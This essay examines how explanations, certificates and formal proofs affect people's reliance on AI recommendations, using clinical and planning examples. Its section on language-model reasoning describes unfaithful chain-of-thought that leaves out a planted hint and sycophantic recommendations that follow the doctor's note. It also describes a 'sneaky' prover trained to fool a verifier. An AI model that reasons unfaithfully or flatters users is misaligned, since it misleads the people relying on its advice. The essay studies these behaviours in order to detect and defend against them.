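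Fok and Weld give two reasons why explaining a system's reasoning rarely exposes its errors. A system can make a bad decision for a credible reason, as with the film review, so the reader sees nothing wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the reader to reject a correct answer. Even a reader who doesn't make that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no work. Explanations do sometimes expose errors. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust it.

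On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Someone else can check that justification even though it doesn't describe how they found the answer. A printout of every weight in a large model would be faithful, but no doctor could use it to verify a treatment.

At best, an explanation can make only part of a recommendation easier to check. Whether a defendant reoffends, or whether this man would live longer with radiotherapy, depends partly on things that are not in his file. Fok and Weld restrict their claim to decisions about individual cases, and accept that explanations may be useful for debugging a model, auditing it, or learning something new from it.

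Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of over-reliance, following a recommendation when it is wrong, because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time. By the usual definition, she over-relies whenever the system is wrong. They would rather judge her strategy, and consider her reliance appropriate if she can expect the system to do better than she would. By that standard, the doctor who follows a program supported by a good trial is relying on it appropriately, even when it turns out to be wrong.

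She might still improve on that policy by spotting exceptions. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure when they see snow. The photographers can do this because they know when the camera tends to fail and can see the scene. They don't need to know how the camera calculated this particular exposure.

### Two experiments with clinicians

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested explanations on 24 intensive-care clinicians. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors, with newer hospital records. Each clinician made decisions about four patients from those records. They treated the first without AI and then saw a different version of the advice for each of the others:

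- a recommendation in words;
- the same, with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the system's assessment of the patient;
- the recommendation with a chart that ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

The researchers picked moments when the system recommended something different from what doctors most often did.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came as words alone, and they said it raised their confidence by 1.08 points more. But they chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% without seeing its recommendation. With 24 decisions for each version, that is ten decisions compared with eight.

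The AI Clinician first assigns the patient to one of 750 states and then looks up the best treatment for that state. The chart of measurements explained only the first step, not why the treatment followed from the state. One clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen was a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the recommendation. Another had expected the system to use central venous pressure and spent effort guessing why the chart showed urea nitrogen instead. Clinicians also rated cases as harder when they saw explanations, although the difference was statistically clear only between the version with ranked treatments and no AI.

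Sivaraman and colleagues grouped the clinicians by how they used the advice, judging from what they said as they worked. Seven ignored it throughout. Twelve "negotiated" with it, for example by accepting the fluids and postponing the vasopressor. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, and two always accepted at least part of it.

Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside. One said that if the system disagreed about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs, do an ultrasound scan and then decide how much to give. These tests would check whether the patient needs fluid, which no chart of the system's inputs can do.

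The study cannot show whether the explanations made decisions better or worse, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. The clinicians also all saw the versions in the same order, so they may have given some of the higher ratings because they had grown used to the system.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) measured clinicians' choices against expert ratings. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. For each patient, five experts had rated 24 drugs as the best choice (1 point), fair (0.5) or the worst (0). The clinicians saw five patients without advice and twelve with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made one recommendation in three wrong, so a clinician who always followed it would have averaged 0.667.

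Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. They ignored much of the good advice but still lost points when the advice was bad. Correct recommendations raised the score to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299, a drop outside the range of chance.

Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with an empty statement that the program used the patient's diagnostic codes, with four features of the patient's history, or with the relevant rules for prescribing, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep. The average scores were:

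| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most harm when it was explained with features of the patient's history. Only this combination differed significantly from having no advice at all. The loss was smallest when the explanation gave prescribing rules, which a psychiatrist can check against her own knowledge. But the scores for the different explanations of wrong advice are too close to show that one kind was safer than another, or that features were worse than no explanation.

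Clinicians in this study found the advice about equally helpful whatever the explanation, whereas those in the sepsis study preferred the version with the chart. Neither set of ratings shows whether an explanation improved decisions. The 220 clinicians always saw a list of five drugs with predicted results, so they had more information than a bare recommendation gives. The score measures how often clinicians picked the option that five experts approved, not how often patients would have recovered.

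### Larger collections of studies

Pooled results are a better guide than so many small experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

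The newest of these analyses, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses software to add new studies as they appear. It draws on almost entirely different experiments but finds the same pattern: people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two did best alone. People also gained more from AI in studies where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which is evidence against the claim that explanations do nothing.

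However, this gain is measured against people working alone, and the table of the doctor's disagreements shows two ways to get it. With the 90% program, she improves from 80% to 90% just by always deferring to it. An explanation that persuaded her to do so would look like a success in this comparison, even if she had learned nothing about which recommendations were right. The studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways.

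A closer test compares AI advice with and without an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), found that explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that highlighted text can be decisive in one task and useless in another.

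### People accept reasons that match their own

If the program may share the doctor's mistakes, its agreement with her choice is weak evidence that the recommendation is right. The same problem arises when she judges the program's reasons. She has no independent list of how much each factor should count, so she compares the explanation with her own idea of what matters.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded how this happens. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession an online biography belonged to. Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with a model's predictions, half explained by feature attribution and half by two similar past cases. The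 model was right on 62.5% of the cases. Participants' accuracy was:

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature attribution | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Across the two tasks, when participants were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 13 of 31 cases with feature attribution, compared with 24 of 38 with similar past cases.

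Participants' comments suggest why. People with a strong view of the answer tended to overrule the model, while people with a weak view looked for mistakes in the explanation and usually deferred if they found none or couldn't understand it. One participant saw the model predict "professor" while highlighting medical words, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. In four of the ten cases where participants abandoned a correct answer after seeing highlights, they followed the model despite disagreeing with its explanation.

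Similar past cases helped partly because they came with the true answers. When the model had been wrong about both of the similar people, participants took that as a warning. The doctor would get less from this method. Her program could show her two similar men, their treatments and whether they lived, but nobody knows which treatment would have been best for either of them.

Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions themselves may have caused some of the errors that appeared with feature attribution. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which past cases worked less well than feature attribution.

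In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team for 18 months as it built a program that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried several methods of explaining the model to clinicians at a Norwegian hospital, but none satisfied them. A simple graph worked instead, by letting the clinicians examine a prediction and compare it with their own assessment.

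This somewhat supports Fok and Weld, because the clinicians cared more about evaluating the prediction than about how the model worked. But Sporsem and colleagues studied trust, with three clinicians and nine infants, and did not show that the graph made anyone's predictions more accurate. Clinicians who trust a program after comparing it with their own assessments may trust it because it agrees with them.

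A recent experiment separated agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

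- go to the party, because being there shows that you care;
- go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation;
- stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants had to choose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. In 40% of choices, they picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that shared both in 31% of choices, and the one that shared only the decision in 29%. The preference is modest, since picking at random would give each adviser a third of the choices.

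When two advisers both recommended the decision that fitted the participant's values, it made no detectable difference whether an adviser also shared the participant's reasons (31% against 29%). The effect therefore isn't a general preference for familiar reasons either. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it starts from what they care about. That would be a healthy way to use an adviser, but an argument in the user's own terms may also lead her to consider a decision she would otherwise reject, whether or not the decision is good.

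The result has limits. The researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. They measured whom people would consult, not whether anyone followed the advice. The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. Compared with the first part of the study, their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons to the one that shared both their decision and their reasons.

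### When a language model writes out its reasoning

A language model may give the doctor several paragraphs about the man's age, blood marker and tumour grade before it recommends radiotherapy. This text is easy to follow and looks much more like a colleague's argument than a bar chart does, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a set of questions and record its answers, then ask again with an added remark that shouldn't decide the answer, such as that a colleague favours radiotherapy. If the model switches to radiotherapy, the remark probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention the remark.

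Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also need to repeat the questions without the hint. Suppose they have 200 questions to which the model did not at first answer "Radiotherapy". When they ask again without the hint, it switches to radiotherapy on ten of them. When they add the hint, it switches on 60, so the hint accounts for about 50 of the changes. Suppose the written reasoning omits the colleague in 45 of those 60 cases. Even if all ten chance switches are among the 45, the reasoning omitted the colleague in about 35 of the 50 changes the hint caused.

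Every sentence in those 35 pieces of reasoning could still be true. The man's marker may be high, and high markers may favour treatment. But the reasoning is unfaithful because the model would have recommended monitoring on the same facts if nobody had mentioned the colleague. The doctor's own note, "I'm inclined to irradiate", can work as a hint in the same way. She sees only one answer, based on one version of the notes, so she can't detect the effect by reading more carefully.

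Unlike the test for sycophancy, this one also checks whether the model's explanation mentions the influence. But it can reveal only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model that always mentions a colleague's opinion may still leave out the effect of the patient's postcode. A model that leaves out hints may also still report other parts of its reasoning accurately. If it needs to write down the steps of a long dose calculation to get the right total, those steps are probably part of how it reached the answer.

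Existing measures of faithfulness in chain-of-thought reasoning also need testing, and Sun includes a framework for examining how reliable they are. Sun considers faithfulness essential because an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Fok and Weld, by contrast, consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

They can both be right, because how much faithfulness matters depends on what the model has written. If it writes that a named guideline prefers radiotherapy for men with three particular findings, the doctor can look up the guideline and the findings, and it doesn't matter whether the model used them. But a statement that radiotherapy seemed better "on balance" gives her nothing to look up, so it is useful only if the model really did weigh the options that way, and weighed them well.

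Even reasons she can check may mislead her about which option is best. A model that recommends radiotherapy because of her note could list three true points in favour of it and leave out the man's bowel disease. She could confirm all three and still choose the wrong treatment.

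## Justifications the user can check without trusting the system

Three true points in favour of radiotherapy don't prove that it is the best treatment. For some decisions, though, there is a complete proof short enough for the user or a simple program to check. Computer scientists call such a proof a *certificate*. It is no weaker if the system that produced it is opaque or sycophantic, because a certificate for a false claim fails the check.

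If a program prints a path through a maze, anyone can trace it with a finger and see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. This check is quick even if the program had to search the whole maze to find the path. But a path that works doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. Fok and Weld also note that a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out, because a different path might avoid the wall. Proving that no option is better takes more than showing one that works, because the system has to rule out every other option.

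It can sometimes do this without listing them. Suppose a route planner sends a driver from home to the hospital by way of the school and the station, which takes 20 + 5 + 30 = 55 minutes. It also prints a number for each place: 0 for home, 20 for the school, 25 for the station and 55 for the hospital. The driver compares these numbers with the driving times on the map:

| Road | Driving time (minutes) | Difference between the two numbers |
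|---|---|---|
| Home to school | 20 | 20 |
| Home to station | 30 | 25 |
| School to station | 5 | 5 |
| School to hospital | 40 | 35 |
| Station to hospital | 30 | 30 |

Every route starts at 0 and ends at 55, and no road raises the number by more than the minutes it takes to drive. So every route takes at least 55 minutes, and none is faster than the one recommended. This check takes more work than tracing the route, because the driver has to look at all five roads instead of the three she will use.

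### Proving that no plan is better

The same approach works for many planning problems. Suppose a radiotherapy department wants to treat as many patients as possible each day. It spends x hours on simple treatments, at three patients an hour, and y hours on complex ones, at two an hour, so it treats 3x + 2y patients. Neither x nor y can be negative, and there are three other limits:

- The machine is free for four hours, so x + y ≤ 4.
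- The physicists have six hours. Each hour of simple treatments takes one hour of their time and each hour of complex treatments takes three, so x + 3y ≤ 6.
- Simple treatments need a nurse who works three hours, so x ≤ 3.

A system recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which treats 11 patients. The manager can confirm that this plan works, since it uses four machine hours, six physicist hours and three nurse hours. To show that no plan is better, the system tells her to double the machine limit and add the nurse limit:

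2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3.

The left side, 3x + 2y, is the number of patients, and the right side is 11, so every plan within the limits treats at most 11 patients. There are infinitely many such plans, because x and y can be fractions, but this one line of arithmetic shows that none of them is better than the system's plan. The manager doesn't need to know how the system found the plan or the numbers 2 and 1.

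Suppose the system had learned to recommend whatever the manager already liked, and she liked last year's timetable of x = 2 and y = 1, which treats eight patients. The system could print that plan but could not certify it as the best. A plan that treats 11 patients satisfies every limit, so the limits cannot be combined into a proof that eight is the maximum. A certificate therefore lets the manager distinguish the best plan from one she already likes, which she could not do by checking whether she agrees with the recommendation.

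This is an example of *linear programming*, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The search for a certificate is itself a linear programming problem, called the *dual*. Multiply the machine limit by a, the physicist limit by b and the nurse limit by c, none of them negative, and add the results:

(a + b + c)x + (a + 3b)y ≤ 4a + 6b + 3c.

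If a + b + c is at least 3 and a + 3b is at least 2, the left side is at least 3x + 2y, so the right side is an upper limit on the number of patients. The dual problem is to make that limit as small as possible. The system's answer was a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1.

Any multipliers that meet the two conditions give a valid limit, though perhaps a loose one. Tripling the machine limit alone gives 12, which shows only that the recommended plan is within one patient of the best. A theorem called *strong duality* guarantees that whenever a linear programming problem has a best option, some choice of multipliers gives a limit exactly equal to its value, so a certificate always exists. A problem with 5,000 limits has a certificate of 5,000 multipliers, which would be tedious to check by hand but which a computer can check in a moment.

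### Algorithms that prove their answers

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that software should routinely use *certifying algorithms*, which return a certificate with every answer. A separate program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the certificate.

Their first example is colouring the points of a network red or green so that no two linked points share a colour. A hospital faces the same problem if it has to divide patients between two wards and keep apart any two who could infect each other. If a division exists, the program prints it, and a nurse can check that each risky pair is separated. If none exists, the program prints a ring with an odd number of patients, each of whom could infect the next. The patients have to alternate between wards around the ring, so the last one ends up in the same ward as the first, whom he could infect. The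 nurse can follow this without knowing the theorem that such a ring exists whenever the division is impossible.

A certificate shows the user that the program's answer is right this time. McConnell and colleagues do not believe that an ordinary program, which would print only "yes" or "no", gives the user any additional information about the network. That goes too far if the program has a good record, because the user then knows how often its answers are right, though not whether this one is.

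The user has to understand why the certificate proves the answer, so a simple checker isn't enough. If the check fails, she should reject the answer, even though it may be correct and only the certificate faulty. She then knows something went wrong but still has to find the right answer.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for finding shortest paths and the largest flow through a network. They also proved that every deterministic program can be made to certify its answers, in a weak sense, without becoming much slower. However, their construction, which they call artificial, requires a formal proof that the program is correct. It would not help with a language model that recommends treatments, because nobody has a proof that the model's recommendations are correct.

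A checker can contain mistakes too, but it is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so it is easier to prove correct. Rizkallah proved a shortest-path checker correct in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. In *Certifying Software Verification*, Beyer (2025) applies the idea of certifying algorithms to tools that verify other software.

### Whether people make the check

A certificate protects the user only if somebody checks it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied when people do this, using mazes and 731 participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion,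 while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a small maze, people can easily find the exit themselves, so a highlighted path saves them little work. In a large one, solving the maze is slow, but following a highlighted path is still fairly quick. The researchers also tested written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace on the maze step by step, and different payments for right answers. The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The figures are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points, and an interval that includes zero means the change may have had no effect.

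| Change | Maze size | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
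| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighting the path clearly helped only in the largest mazes, where it also seemed to make people's answers more accurate. Written directions contained the same proof, yet people who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Evidently, people needed a proof that was easy to check.

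The effect of the bonus also makes sense, because participants earn more by checking when the bonus is higher. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, and a participant who notices the error then finds the right exit, checking earns her an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one.

In an exploratory test, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the suggested path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result is hardly surprising. Software that can detect where a path becomes illegal could also reject the path automatically, making human review unnecessary.

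The mazes were an unusually favourable case. Because only one exit could be reached, a valid path to it also proved that the other three were wrong. Participants were solving puzzles for small payments, and the simulated AI's mistakes were always visible on the path. The doctor has no picture that would show a wrong treatment as clearly as a maze shows a path crossing a wall.

### Sources and calculations

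Most advice comes with looser support than a certificate. A program might recommend radiotherapy and quote a sentence from a clinical trial. The doctor can then check whether the trial exists, whether the report contains that sentence, and whether the patients were like hers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that such a check covers the content of the sources but not the AI's reasoning about them. If the program quotes two trials with conflicting results and follows one of them, its judgement can be wrong even if every quotation is accurate. They cite a 2025 study in which legal research tools gave false information in 17–33% of queries even though the tools retrieved documents to support their answers. Newer tools may do better.

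Liu and colleagues propose also writing down the reasoning, in records that state a claim, the evidence for it, the cases it covers and who has checked it. A specialist could examine the rule "a high marker outweighs a low tumour grade" once, and thousands of doctors could use her verdict, which would make checking much less work for each of them. But a doctor who accepts the record without examining the evidence is relying on the specialist's approval, and specialists can make the same mistake as one another.

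A program can also print a calculation for the user to repeat. If it gives the inputs and weights behind its score for radiotherapy, the doctor can redo the sum in a minute, or change an input and see whether the recommendation changes. These checks would expose an arithmetic error or a wrong age, but not a wrong weight.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check. In the programming language Lean, they write the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. The check is the same whether the proof comes from a student, a professor or an AI.

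This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI released far more mathematics than people could quickly review. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

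The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried about the more than half that had no Lean version. Even experts read these proofs slowly. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

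Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written version may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to turn this proof into Lean code. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but a user who took this as confirmation of her own proof would have been mistaken.

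Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which it announced in September with a paper and Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

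How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. A mathematician who wants to use an estimate from the paper needs to know that the estimate itself is right. Someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper. The doctor choosing a treatment is like this second reader, because a valid proof that radiotherapy was best would be enough even if the program's written explanation was wrong.

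She would still have to check that the formal theorem said what she thought it said. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical language in general. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that makes it easier to compare a formal proof with a detailed written one, but does not claim that the checker can decide whether they match. For a theorem, people may have to read only a page of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of proof.

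In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times, the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until it is published, other mathematicians can't check it, much like a doctor who sees only the word "Radiotherapy" and can't check the reasons for it.

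### Training a model to write checkable answers

Most answers from language models are in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check. A developer can instead train the model to write solutions that are easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this by setting models against each other, in repeated rounds:

1. They train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
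2. They train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. They train a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. They use the new solutions to improve the verifier, and start again.

The sneaky prover is there to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the verifier might learn to accept anything that looked tidy. As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool.

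The researchers also gave the solutions to people with limited time. As the provers' training progressed, these people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So writing for a weak checker made correct solutions easier for people to recognise, but it also made mistakes harder for them to catch. Users benefit only if the developer gives them the helpful prover, and they can't confirm this from a single answer.

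The method also needs problems whose answers the developer already knows, because she has to reward one prover for being right and the other for being wrong. She could train a model this way on dose calculations, but not on which treatment would keep this man alive longest. A model trained on calculations might also explain treatment choices more clearly, but clearer reasons would not prove the choice right. In *debate*, a related method, a second model argues against the first one's answer.

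### What a certificate cannot settle

For many choices, no short proof is known that the recommended option is the best. Suppose a nurse has to visit 20 patients and return to the clinic where she started, and a planner recommends a round trip of 100 kilometres. She can confirm the length by adding up the distances. But there are more than 10¹⁸ possible round trips, and no known general method always produces a quickly checkable proof that one is the shortest. The planner may still be able to prove a limit, for example that every round trip is at least 95 kilometres long. The recommended trip is then at most about 5% longer than the shortest, which is good enough for most purposes.

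The doctor has only three treatments to compare, but the man's survival depends partly on things that are not in his file, so nothing in the file can prove which is best. The program could let her check a narrower claim, that a named guideline recommends radiotherapy for men with his findings. She would then find out if the program had misread or invented the guideline, but she would confirm only that the guideline recommends radiotherapy, not that it is the best treatment for him.

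Even a correct certificate covers only the objective and data that somebody entered. In the radiotherapy department, the proof that 11 patients is the maximum assumes that the physicists have six hours. If they have only four, the recommended plan is impossible, even though the arithmetic is correct. The objective can also be wrong. Suppose each patient who needs a complex treatment benefits six times as much as one who needs a simple treatment. The department should then maximise 3x + 12y instead of 3x + 2y. The recommended plan scores 21 on this measure, while two hours of complex treatments and no simple ones score 24. The second plan treats only four patients, so a manager who relied on a certificate for the number of patients would reject it.

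People may also skip a check that they could make. If the doctor sees 30 patients a day and needs five minutes to compare each recommendation with the guideline, checking them all would take two and a half hours. A computer can do part of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the file is accurate. The hospital could pick recommendations at random and have a colleague check those thoroughly. If 5% of the program's justifications were faulty, checking 60 recommendations this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty justification. The hospital would then know that the program makes mistakes, but not which of the unchecked recommendations were wrong.

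## Showing the other options and the case against the recommended one

Even if nobody can prove to the doctor that radiotherapy is best, she can still ask for the case for the other treatments and the case against radiotherapy. A bare recommendation leaves both out, and there is some evidence that people who see a single answer stop asking themselves whether they know enough to decide.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the last experiment, some participants saw the model's answer automatically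 with each question, and some gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| | No advice | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 27% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 14% |

People who saw the advice answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one. With money at stake, they lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without advice. In an earlier experiment in the series, letting people choose whether to see the advice raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

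The model was almost always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether a model that is usually right would cause as large a drop in how often people decline to answer. With such a model, answering would often be sensible. Nobody in the experiments saw two conflicting answers, so the results also don't show that an alternative would have made people more careful. The researchers only suggest that a search engine might, by turning up sources that disagree. For the doctor, declining to answer would mean ordering another scan or asking a colleague before she treats the man.

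### Why this option and not that one

The simplest addition to a recommendation is a *contrastive explanation*, which says why one option was recommended over another, such as radiotherapy over monitoring. The scoring program from the discussion of process explanations gave this man a score of +0.9, and it prints "Radiotherapy" for any score above zero. Each unit of the blood marker adds 0.5 to the score. The program could report that his high marker outweighed his low tumour grade, and that it would have printed "Monitoring" if the marker had been two units lower. If the doctor knows that the laboratory's results often vary by that much, she has a reason to repeat the test.

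Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that such explanations give only reasons for the recommended option and against the alternatives. The doctor doesn't learn what might make monitoring the right choice and can't compare surgery with monitoring.

Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which doesn't have to recommend anything. The user picks a hypothesis, and the program lists the evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could fall into any of seven categories, and the program highlights the three most likely. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location and colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then do the same for melanoma before she makes the final diagnosis.

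This can work even if the doctor already favours one treatment. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers favoured one diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. A doctor who leans towards radiotherapy could likewise use the program to look for evidence against it.

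Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to explore. He admits that it will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Weighing the evidence for two options

One way to measure how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis is its *weight of evidence*. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a hypothesis h and a finding x as

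woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

The fraction compares how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with zero weight does neither.

Suppose the doctor is choosing between radiotherapy, which she would want for an aggressive tumour, and monitoring, which she would want for a slow-growing one. The hospital has records of men whose tumours later turned out to be one or the other. With made-up figures and natural logarithms, the weights for this man are:

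| Finding | Aggressive tumours with it | Slow-growing tumours with it | Weight for "aggressive" (radiotherapy) | Weight for "slow-growing" (monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood marker | 60% | 20% | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Low tumour grade | 30% | 60% | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| No growth since the last scan | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | +0.92 |
| Total | | | −0.51 | +0.51 |

If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, a total of −0.51 puts the odds of an aggressive tumour at e^−0.51, or 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 38%. The last two columns mirror each other because there are only two hypotheses. With three or more hypotheses, "not h" combines all the others, and the same finding can support two hypotheses at once.

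The table shows the doctor the strongest point against monitoring, the high marker, which the word "Monitoring" alone would have left out. But adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent among men with the same kind of tumour. If low-grade tumours hardly ever grow between scans, adding the weights of the last two findings largely counts the same fact twice. Without the scan, the total for "aggressive" becomes +0.41 and the probability rises to 60%.

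The more likely hypothesis also doesn't always lead to the better treatment. Suppose that ten-year survival under monitoring is 95% for slow-growing tumours and 60% for aggressive ones, and that radiotherapy gives 90% for both. With a 38% chance that the tumour is aggressive, monitoring gives this man about 82%, so radiotherapy is better for survival even though his tumour is probably slow-growing. Monitoring would give better survival only if the chance of an aggressive tumour were below one in seven. The doctor has to combine the evidence with the likely results of each treatment and the man's wishes, and Miller accepts that evaluative AI doesn't help find out what people value.

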